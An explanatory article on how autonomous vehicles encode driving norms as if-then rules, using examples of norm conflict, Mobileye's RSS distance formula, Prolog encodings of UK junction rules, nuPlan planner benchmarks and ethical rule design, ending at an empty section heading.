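# If-then rules for autonomous vehicles and their limits when driving norms interact

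## What an if-then driving rule is and where it sits in the car

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software. The most advanced ones run with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered more than 200 million miles that way by the time it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Because these cars share the road with people, they have to respect the norms people drive by. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that may come from traffic law, ethics or custom. The simplest way to write a norm for a machine is as a conditional, such as "if the light is red, stop before the line." A single conditional causes little trouble, but there is dispute over what happens when many apply at once, and whether conditionals must then be replaced by more expressive logics.

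### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the scene, such as the positions of a van and a solid line. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses what the car does, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. According to *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of General Motors' approach, the main attraction of this layout is that engineers can inspect and test each stage separately, and its weakness is that it adapts poorly to new places and rare events.

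Planning often has two levels. A behaviour planner selects a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change, and a motion planner then computes the trajectory, meaning the exact path and speed (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*).

An end-to-end system replaces the stages with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory or a steering command. This can make written rules hard to apply. Software can test the condition "the centre line is solid" only if some part of it outputs the line type, and a pure end-to-end network need not do so.

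### Rules, rule sets and state machines

An if-then rule (or conditional rule) requires, forbids or permits an action by the car when a condition on the situation holds. In its plain form, the condition combines facts about the present situation with "and", "or" and "not", and the rule carries no information about how it ranks against other rules. To apply a rule set, the software tests each rule's condition against the current scene and collects the conclusions of the rules whose conditions hold. It does not compare those conclusions with one another.

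A finite-state machine adds a little memory by tracking which of a fixed list of modes the car is in, such as lane-keeping, turning or yielding. Each mode has a list of conditions that switch the car into another. Every switch is an if-then rule whose condition includes the current mode, so the same gap in traffic can trigger a turn in one mode and nothing in another. Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that connects a finite-state machine to a database of traffic regulations. The software recognises the scene, looks up the regulations that apply and rules out every manoeuvre that would break one. In a no-passing zone, for example, it rules out lane changes for overtaking. This filtering works as long as at least one manoeuvre remains.

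The "then" part of a rule can be an obligation, which requires an action; a prohibition, which forbids one; or a permission, which allows an action without requiring it and so cannot be violated. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken examined the Dutch code and found that traffic law relies on obligations more than the rest of criminal law does. Its permissions mostly serve as exceptions. For example, drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, but cyclists may ride in pairs.

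Mixing up the kinds of rule leads to mistakes. Prakken reads a speed limit as a prohibition on driving faster than the number on the sign, although it looks like a permission to drive at any speed up to that number. In his example, Google had capped its test cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones, and Californian police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. California forbids driving so slowly as to block normal traffic. If the speed limit were a permission, it would conflict with that rule. If both rules are prohibitions, a driver can obey both by going a bit faster.

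### Building in, reasoning, training

How does a norm get from the statute book into a car's behaviour? Prakken distinguishes three routes.

Under regimentation, designers build the vehicle so that unlawful behaviour cannot occur, and they verify this before the vehicle goes on the road. They may use model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for any run that breaks a requirement. The car holds no representation of the law. Regimentation gives the strongest guarantee, but it depends on designers foreseeing what the car will encounter, and Prakken thinks it becomes less useful as the surroundings get more complicated.

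Under the reasoning approach, the car stores explicit rules and works out what they require as it drives. Legal software has done similar work for decades, but it advised a person who could overrule it, and there is usually no time to do that in a moving car.

The training approach uses machine learning to teach the car lawful habits from many examples, without explicit legal reasoning. Developers test the car for compliance, but testing doesn't guarantee it.

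Prakken argues that regimented and trained cars need written rules too, as a specification to check them against, and he wants that specification in a formal language. Dutch traffic rules override one another, so checking whether a car drove lawfully can involve several articles at once. Developers have often tested cars with "play books" instead, which are collections of scenarios that the car must handle. Prakken repeats an earlier warning from Leenes and Lucivero that such scenarios may cover the law incompletely, and that the gaps are hard to find because the law is only implicit in them.

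Prakken also doubts that autonomous vehicles should aim to obey the law perfectly. Drivers pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden if nothing is coming, and most onlookers accept it. He therefore calls the behaviour of autonomous systems "rule-guided" rather than "rule-governed", but insists that even a rule-guided design has to state what the law requires.

### Where the rules sit in 2026

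Developers now mix these approaches, and the written rules turn up in different parts of the system.

Some rules constrain the planner. Urmson (2024) writes in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that the trucking company Aurora encodes what it calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights, and lets its system learn everything else from expert drivers. He gives the example of changing lanes into a tight gap, where the car must judge whether another driver who slows slightly is inviting it in. He sees no simple set of logical statements that gives the right answer, and he expects a purely logic-based car to fail.

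More commonly, the rules sit in a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the planner's proposals. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard layer that verifies the trajectories generated by the company's learned driver, and a 2026 Waymo post says the layer checks them against physical constraints and traffic laws. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, places its published safe-distance model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), outside the learned decision-maker to reject dangerous proposals. The chipmaker NVIDIA surrounds AI driving models with deterministic, rule-based functions.

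These monitors differ more than their descriptions suggest. NVIDIA's examples, such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning, concern collisions far more than right of way. Waymo's layer covers traffic law, but it is itself an AI system that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), and Waymo does not state whether any of that law is written as if-then rules.

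Developers also use rules in training and testing, before the car drives. Agarwal writes that General Motors rewards progress in training and penalises collisions and boundary violations, which keeps the learned behaviour in line with explicit rules. The rules here serve as a specification. Waymo uses them as test criteria in the Waymo Critic, a model that reviews driving logs and simulations and flags bad driving, including breaches of traffic law.

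Tesla is the main holdout. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, its head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), describes a single network that turns camera images into driving actions, and he defends it with the example of a puddle. If a car has one rule to stay out of the oncoming lane and another to avoid puddles, which one it should break depends on whether another car is coming and whether the cameras can see far enough to tell. Elluswamy concludes that independent rules cannot settle this. He has called such choices "mini-trolley problems", in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, and he expects a network trained on human driving to learn human values as well as how to drive.

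Urmson's stop-sign example answers that last point fairly well. People often roll through stop signs, so a system that imitates them faithfully will too, until someone patches in a rule. He predicted in 2024 that any system sold as end-to-end would end up with such patches. Waymo's head of onboard software has also called reliance on a single network risky, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). All of these people have a commercial interest in what they say, and each is describing rivals' systems as well as their own. Still, the developers that keep explicit rules use them fairly consistently to limit, train or grade a learned model that proposes how to drive.

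### A stalled van, an ambulance and an officer

A car is stopped behind a stalled van on a street with one lane in each direction. Parked cars line the kerb, so the car can pass the van only by crossing the solid centre line. An ambulance comes up behind with its siren on. A police officer in the road waves the car across the line. Four rules affect what the car should do.

| Rule | If | Then | What it requires here |
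|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the centre line is solid | do not cross it | stay |
| R2 | an emergency vehicle approaches from behind | make way | cross |
| R3 | an officer signals | follow the signal | cross |
| R4 | an oncoming vehicle is too close | do not enter its lane | stay, if one is coming |

Few people would object to any of these rules on its own. Solid lines mark places where pulling out is dangerous. A patient may die if the ambulance is delayed. An officer may see traffic that the van hides from the car, and Dutch law, for example, requires road users to follow officers' instructions. R4 prevents head-on collisions.

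Together, these rules leave the car with no lawful option. If it stays, it breaks R2 and R3. If it crosses, it breaks R1, and also R4 when there is oncoming traffic. It can't reverse because the ambulance is behind it. This is a norm conflict, a situation in which two or more norms apply and the car cannot obey them all.

A designer could easily miss this conflict, because testing the rules one at a time would reveal no fault in any of them. If the van and the parked cars stay fixed and each of the four conditions either holds or fails, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. In five of them, at most one rule applies, so nothing can clash. In two more, the rules agree. A solid line and an oncoming vehicle both keep the car where it is, while an ambulance and an officer both require it to cross. In the remaining nine, at least one rule requires crossing while another forbids it.

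The counting also assumes that the car knows which conditions hold, which is a strong assumption for R3. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's cars detected pedestrians as column-shaped blurs and could not have recognized an officer waving for traffic to stop. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, to read hand signals, but it describes such models as too slow to control the car in real time.

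### The argument under test

The case for leaving if-then rules behind has three premises:

1. Driving norms interact. Several apply at once, and what the car ought to do depends on the combination.
2. Plain if-then rules cannot represent this interaction.
3. Richer logics can.

If all three hold, a car subject to many norms needs a richer logic than a list of conditionals.

Driving rules do seem to conflict. Manas and colleagues report that in real driving, often no single action can satisfy all the rules that apply. The Dutch traffic code has articles that serve only to establish which instruction prevails. Mobileye's RSS allows a car to violate lane markings to avoid a sudden crash, provided that it does not cause another.

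Most of the disagreement is over the second premise, and much of it concerns what "cannot" means. If an engineer rewrites R1 as "if the line is solid, and no officer is signalling, and no emergency vehicle is behind, do not cross", it is still a plain if-then rule. The engineer could also list all sixteen situations with a verdict for each. With twenty yes-or-no conditions, the table would have more than a million rows. That is unworkable in practice, but the problem is succinctness (how briefly a language can state something), not expressive power (whether it can state it at all).

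Prakken goes further and holds that if-then rules are enough for the Dutch traffic regulations, without a systematic account of time. His version has labels for obligation and permission and a way to express which norms conflict, so it is somewhat more than a bare list. He also considers only one country's traffic law and mostly leaves out ethics. Even so, anyone defending the second premise has to answer him.

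Prakken is more cautious about the third premise. The logics he recommends handle conflicts that somebody has foreseen and written down, but they do not determine when a situation calls for an unwritten exception or what counts as "danger".

The argument for richer logics also depends on a further assumption, that somebody has to write the norms down. Elluswamy accepts something close to the first two premises but reaches the opposite conclusion, that developers should stop writing driving rules and train a network on the whole scene. The best support for the assumption is Prakken's point about specifications. A trained car may drive without consulting any rule, but its developer still needs some statement of the law to judge whether it drove lawfully.

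## What conditional rules do well

Conditional rules have lasted in driving software largely because they help the people who build and regulate the car. People who don't program can read them, and engineers can trace a decision to the rule behind it. Developers can check the rules before the car drives and update them for a change in the law by editing one passage. Separately, a simulator called nuPlan has produced a good deal of evidence on how well cars drive using hand-written rules.

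### Reading the rules and tracing decisions

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, took the junction rules of the UK Highway Code, numbers 170 to 183, and wrote them in Logical English. This is a restricted form of English that software translates into the programming language Prolog. Rule 171, for example, covers junctions marked by a stop sign and a solid white line. Drivers must halt before crossing the line and then wait for a "safe gap", which the Code does not define. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, encode the duty to stop. In simplified form, the Prolog looks like this:

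```
must(Car, stop_behind_line) :-
    at_junction(Car),
    sees(Car, stop_sign),
    sees(Car, solid_white_line).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and", so this is an if-then rule with three conditions. The Logical English version expresses the same rule in ordinary words. It keeps the Code's distinction between "must", which marks a legal duty, and "should", which marks advice that courts can still use as evidence.

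Readability is most useful when a rule has been encoded wrongly. Under Rule 170, drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The encoded rule requires a vehicle at a junction and a pedestrian who is crossing or waiting, but it omits the condition that the vehicle is turning. A car going straight on would therefore also have to give way to someone waiting at the side road. A traffic lawyer could spot this mistake by reading three lines, whereas in a neural network it would show up only in the driving.

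The car's decisions can be traced because it queries the rules before it acts, for instance on whether it may enter the junction, and the system logs the scene, the query and the result. Prolog can also return the rules and facts that led to the answer. Sartor and colleagues use the same rules to judge violations afterwards. When a car and an ambulance cross on red, a simulated roadside monitor flags both. A second program, the validator, then applies the rules and classifies the car's violation as punishable and the ambulance's as excused.

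The tests were small. The world in *Mind the Gaps* has three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Sartor and Wyner add a series of separate scenarios and a link to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. Both papers show that the encoding runs, but neither measures how often the answers are right or how quickly they arrive. Both also assume correct sensor readings, so a trace can show that the car stopped because its software reported a stop sign, but not whether the sign was really there.

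### Changing the law in one place

Sartor and Wyner keep the traffic rules in a module separate from perception and control, so that a car could load a different set when it enters another country. They also separate exceptions from the rules they modify. A fuller version of rule 171 applies only if no exception covers the vehicle, and separate lines define the exceptions, such as being an emergency vehicle. If lawmakers exempted another type of vehicle, a programmer could add a line without changing rule 171. As with R1, the exceptions could also be written into the rule itself, so separating them makes the rules easier to maintain but doesn't increase what they can express.

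This convenience carries a risk, because the exception for emergency vehicles doesn't mention rule 171 and would also switch off any other rule that used the same condition. Another line exempts any vehicle that has a "justification", without limiting what counts as one. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as work in progress. Still, whoever edits a shared definition has to know which rules depend on it.

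### Checking the rules before the car drives

Mobileye's RSS is the best-known attempt to prove driving rules safe in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours and call for self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that rate would take around a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and developers would have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of that distance.

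RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The gap runs from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. The symbols are:

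- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time;
- b_min, the least braking that the rear car must apply after the response time;
- b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car allows for from the front car.

The formula covers the worst case within those limits, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates for ρ seconds before it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

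Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The gap depends heavily on the chosen values. Halving the response time cuts it to 40.4 m. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that stops instantly, the gap would grow to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this much caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

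A conditional duty applies once the gap falls below the minimum. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is still too short. The software needs a clock that starts when the gap becomes unsafe, so the rule already depends on slightly more than the present scene.

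The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction. The rear car starts at a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to the minimum, and at that moment there is just enough room for the required response. The car therefore regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their proof uses the condition that, throughout the drive, the rear car would stop behind the front car if the rear car braked at b_min and the front car at b_max. They then derived specific controllers from the proved model, translated them into Python while preserving the proof, and generated monitors that detect during a drive when the cars' behaviour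 no longer fits the model.

The guarantee assumes that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. It also assumes that the rear car responds within ρ, can brake at b_min, and measures the gap and the speeds accurately. The value of b_min has to be lower on ice. Even if these assumptions hold, someone else may hit the car. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if its neighbours steer into it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only for a car that never causes an accident. They prove that there would be no collisions if every road user complied with the rules.

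RSS also avoids norm conflicts through its choice of rules. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle separately and then obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they leave out a duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because a car with that duty might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

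Traffic law contains duties of this kind. In the stalled-van example, R2 requires the car to make way for an ambulance coming up behind it. Engineers can leave a rule out of a safety model if it would cause conflicts, but a car subject to the traffic code can't drop a legal duty for that reason. RSS is therefore good evidence that engineers can verify conditional rules in advance, but weaker evidence about rules that nobody selected for compatibility. Its original equations also don't state obligations in a form that supports logical deduction. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) addresses this gap with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

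### Using rules to train a model

Written rules can shape a model that does not consult them while driving. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that takes in a camera image, the state of the car and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from CARLA. They then refined it with reinforcement learning and three checks based on the Highway Code:

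- The speed check takes the lowest of the speeds appropriate to the road layout, other road users, weather and visibility.
- The distance check multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest factor for traffic, visibility, road condition or vehicle type.
- The yielding check requires the car to slow down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing.

A separate vision-language model supplies facts about the scene, such as whether the road is wet, and a logic engine determines which checks apply. For each scene, the driving model proposes four actions. A simple model of the car's motion projects each action a short way ahead, and each applicable check scores it +1 or −1. The reward is essentially the average score minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrated action.

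On about 3,600 held-out images, the best of three training methods raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The scores for each rule, which run from −1 to +1, show differences that the overall rate hides. Speed rose from 0.92 to 1.00, distance only from 0.75 to 0.80, and yielding from −1.00 to 1.00. Before the rule-based training, the model had failed to yield in every image where the check applied, even though it passed 92.9% overall.

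These results also support Urmson's worry about imitation. On icy roads, the imitation-trained model passed the speed check in only 43.6% of cases, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules. Training with the checks raised the figure to 100%.

The improvement warrants caution because the model only predicted actions for recorded images and never drove a car, even in simulation. It was also trained and graded on the same checks. Its reward contained no term for completing the journey, and the best version braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with roughly 30% for the other two. Extra braking helps with all three checks, and none of them corresponds to California's ban on driving so slowly as to block traffic.

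Dagda and colleagues also retrained the best version, leaving out one rule each time, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The yielding results don't fit this conclusion well. Yielding violations rose from zero to 6.1% without the yielding rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, even though the yielding rule was still in the reward. The rules seem to interact during training as well. Developers would also have to retrain the model after changing a check, which removes some of the convenience of making the edit in one place.

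### Hand-written planners in ordinary traffic

None of this shows that planners using simple rules drive well. The nuPlan simulator, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, allows a more direct comparison. A planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds in each scenario and receives a score from 0 to 100. In non-reactive tests, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In reactive tests, they follow a simple driving model and respond to the car. As *Mosaic* (2026) explains, serious failures such as causing a collision reduce a scenario's score to zero, while progress, comfort and similar measures are combined in a weighted average.

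*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner called PDM-Closed. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an older formula for keeping to a target speed while slowing behind the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions across the lane to produce 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates four seconds of driving for each, scores them for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If the best trajectory would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

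On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 in non-reactive traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. IDM alone scored 76 and 77, and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72. A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, but its learned component adjusted only the trajectory beyond two seconds and did not improve the driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the benchmark's own paper, also describes the top closed-loop entry as mostly rule-based.

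Researchers in this area use "rule-based" loosely. PDM-Closed is hand-written, but it chooses by comparing scores rather than working through a list of legal conditionals. Its scoring function also closely resembles the benchmark's, and the simulator gives it perfect knowledge of where everything is. The result is strong evidence that a few hand-written principles can handle ordinary traffic, but we can infer little from it about whether conditionals can represent traffic law.

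### The same planners in unusual traffic

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) tested how much this and similar limits matter by adding obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios. Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios. The table compares PDM-Closed with DTPP, which they consider the best learned planner they tested, and with a hybrid in which the language model Llama-7B selects a manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carries it out.

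| Situation | PDM-Closed | DTPP | PDM-Closed with Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 | 10 | 93 |
| Pedestrian crossing unlawfully | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 | 28 |
| Accident site | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 62 | 40 | 81 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 62 | 36 | 48 |
| Lane change, dense traffic | 62 | 34 | 80 |
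| Overall | 42 | 25 | 53 |

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on ordinary scenarios to 42, but it still beat every existing planner in the study. Its lane-change scores overstate its performance, because it avoided every collision in those scenarios but never reached the required lane. At accident sites it stopped behind the crashed cars and stayed there. It overtook a parked car only in the easiest of ten scenarios, with no oncoming traffic. The learned planners had more freedom to leave the lane, but several of them drove off the road or into other vehicles when they did.

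Later results are mixed. Researchers built another test set, Test14-hard, from scenarios where PDM-Closed performs poorly. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports that in non-reactive traffic on this set, PDM-Closed scored 65.08 and Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 75.99. In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored higher, with 75.19 against 69.22. *RAD-LAD* (2026) cautions that tests of rare situations partly reflect the fixed design of PDM-Closed, and reports that a rule-based planner with replanning significantly outperforms it.

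On ordinary scenarios, learned planners have largely caught up with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed. The planner in *CaRL* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning, scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic on Val14. In July 2026, the system in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* scored 93.02 in non-reactive traffic, just above PDM-Closed's 92.84, but only 84.05 in reactive traffic, where PDM-Closed scored 92.12. By October, the learned planner in *ExecDiffuser* averaged 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.49 for PDM-Closed. The planner in *GRID-Planner* (2026) scored 71.15 on Test14-hard with reactive traffic, still below PDM-Closed.

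Hand-written planners have improved too. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (November 2026) tests a classical planner that searches a grid of possible trajectories. With reactive traffic, the planner scored 90.0 on Val14 and 79.3 on Test14-hard, though the paper finds that no planner is best everywhere. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) write that the field has moved from rule-based planners towards generative ones, but that the generative planners remain brittle in rare interactions such as aggressive cut-ins.

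Some of the scores need careful interpretation. The other vehicles in nuPlan's reactive tests follow IDM, the same model that PDM-Closed builds on. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with more realistic learned traffic, rule-based planners lost their advantage and learned planners improved. Scores on interPlan are hard to compare across papers, since *ExecDiffuser* lists Diffusion Planner at 24.71 and *G2DP* (2026) lists it at 52.90.

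The drop from 92 to 42 seems to come from missing manoeuvres rather than a need for richer logic. PDM-Closed had no way to change lanes or go around a crash. The hybrid with Llama-7B added a short list of manoeuvres, such as merging, overtaking and waiting, and the score rose to 53 with the same hand-written motion planner. Llama-7B is a small model by 2026 standards, and it often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car got stuck.

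The overtaking and accident scenarios come closer to a norm conflict, because the car can pass only by entering the oncoming lane. nuPlan normally penalises driving against the direction of traffic, but Hallgarten and colleagues turned that penalty off for these scenarios, in effect writing the exception into the benchmark by hand.

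## Ethical principles written as conditional rules

When Hallgarten and colleagues turned off the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane, they made a moral judgement as well as a technical one. They took getting past a crash site to be a good enough reason for doing something that is usually wrong. A designer could write such judgements down as rules for the car. The case for doing so has three premises:

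1. A moral judgement about a driving situation rests on reasons.
2. Reasons are general, so each judgement can take the form "if these facts hold, do this."
3. A finite list of such conditionals can cover driving.

### From reasons to rules

Hooker and Kim defend the first two premises in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They argue that actions and mere behaviour both have physical causes, but an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons for it. Anyone who acts for reasons is therefore following a conditional, "if these reasons apply, do this", which Hooker and Kim call an action plan. Programmers can easily put such conditionals into a machine. On this account the moral agent is the programmer rather than the car, so the ethical question is which rules a person may put into a car.

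The conditions in an action plan must be jointly sufficient, meaning that the agent acts whenever they all hold. The plan must also be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren to beat traffic when late for an appointment with the boss. The driver would do the same when late to collect the children from day care, so the boss is not part of the real reason. The actual plan is closer to "if being on time really matters, I will be late without the siren, and I can get away with it, use the siren."

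A plan is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted on them. The siren plan fails this test because if all ambulance drivers behaved this way, the city would crack down and nobody would get away with it. The narrow version about the boss would pass because that situation is rare. Without the generality requirement, a programmer could get almost any bad rule through the test by adding details.

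Asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule is less hypothetical for a robotaxi fleet than for people, since thousands of cars may run the same software. One driver can benefit from the rule "if the queue for the exit is long and there is a gap near the front, merge there." If every car followed it, there would be no orderly queue, so the advantage would disappear.

The test can only reject rules, though, not generate them, and its sufficiency condition causes problems when norms conflict. In the stalled-van example, R1 makes a solid line sufficient for staying put, and R3 makes an officer's signal sufficient for crossing. Nobody can hold both as action plans when an officer is waving cars across a solid line. One of them needs another condition, such as "and no officer is signalling." Hooker and Kim therefore give good support to the if-then form, but only for rules that already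 mention all their exceptions, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

### Whether anyone can finish the list

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, uses Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to argue against the third premise. Adapted to cars, the first law says that a vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A car that followed this law literally could not brake hard to avoid a collision, because braking might give its passengers whiplash. It might never leave the driveway, since any trip carries some risk. Programmers could keep adding clarifications, but Goodall thinks this is close to futile, because cars will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs. Someone would also need the authority to decide what is right for each addition, and moral philosophers have reached no consensus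 for that person to apply.

The whiplash example is the weaker part of this argument. It shows that an absolute ban on harm is a badly written rule. A better rule would compare the harm from whiplash with the harm from the collision, although it would have to use amounts of harm as well as yes-or-no conditions.

The objection that the rules are incomplete is harder to answer. A list of rules can always produce some output if it ends with a default, and Goodall proposes that the car brake and evade when the rules don't cover a situation, conflict or are uncertain. This makes the list formally complete but doesn't ensure that the output is right. In the stalled-van example, a car that brakes stays where it is, with the ambulance stuck behind it.

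This counts little against conditionals in particular, since a richer logic would not supply the missing norm either.

 

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, agree that nobody can write explicit rules for every situation. They add that training data cannot cover every situation either, because crashes are rare, and that a car trained on examples cannot justify its choices afterwards.

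Goodall's remedy is to start with rules, then add a neural network trained on people's ethical ratings of crashes and near-crashes, with the rules still in force as boundaries. In 2014 he wrote that the software for the second step did not exist. Most developers now use a similar design, in which written rules limit a learned planner, although they train the planner mainly to drive well rather than on moral ratings.

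### Duties as constraints, considerations as costs

A planner needs principles in a form it can compute with. Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) develop one in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. A strict duty becomes a constraint that the trajectory must satisfy. A consideration that the car should weigh against others, such as passenger comfort, becomes a term in a cost function, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest total cost. They conclude that neither strict duties nor weighed considerations are enough alone.

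Mathematicians call a problem infeasible when no solution satisfies all its constraints, and Gerdes and Thornton describe a dilemma in these terms. Such conflicts become more common as a designer adds duties. Since a moving car has to do something, Gerdes and Thornton suggest soft constraints. A soft constraint holds as long as the car can satisfy all its constraints at once. When it can't, the planner may violate the soft constraint, but with a very high penalty.

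Suppose a cyclist wobbles out from the kerb, and the car is too close to stop behind. On its present course it would pass with 0.9 m to spare, but it owes the cyclist 1.5 m. The solid centre line is 0.4 m to the car's left. If the car moves y metres left, the duty to the cyclist requires y ≥ 0.6 and the line requires y ≤ 0.4. No value of y satisfies both. With soft constraints, the planner might minimise

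100·max(0, 0.6 − y) + 10·max(0, y − 0.4).

| Move left (y) | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 11 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0.2 m | 2 |

The car moves 0.6 m and crosses the line by 20 cm. If the designer swapped the two weights, the car would move only as far as the line and pass the cyclist with 1.3 m to spare.

The weight must also be large enough for the planner to treat clearance as a duty rather than a minor cost. Suppose the cyclist is closer to the kerb, so that moving 0.3 m is enough, and the planner adds a comfort cost of 5 for each metre of sideways movement. Moving 10 cm less would save 0.5 in comfort and add 10 for missing clearance, so the car gives the cyclist the full 1.5 m. With a clearance weight of only 4 per metre, moving over would add more to the comfort cost than it removed from the clearance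 cost, so the car would not move over at all.

This scheme still uses conditionals, because "if the centre line is solid, then y ≤ 0.4" switches the constraint on. But the weights that settle the conflict are not in the conditionals, and somebody has to defend them. With a weight of 100 on clearance and 10 on the centre line, 10 cm of missing clearance counts as much as a metre over the line. Gerdes and Thornton would put the protection of human life at the top of the hierarchy, which is hard to dispute but doesn't help when every option puts lives at risk.

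Goodall illustrates the difficulty with an oncoming bus that drifts into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which he rates as moderate. It can also try to squeeze past, which ends in a severe crash unless the bus swings back. His formula multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 6, squeezing past is the better choice only when the bus has more than a 40% chance of swinging back. Choosing those severity values is the moral problem. If designers measured severity by insurance costs, the car would aim for the cheaper of two vehicles, or for a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

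Hooker and Kim object to scores more generally. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the wrong done to the manager must count as −10,001 or lower to prevent this, but with one shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason the manager's rights should depend on how many people stand to gain. A hard constraint avoids this problem, but a soft one still has it whenever the duties conflict.

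### Breaking a traffic rule to avoid a collision

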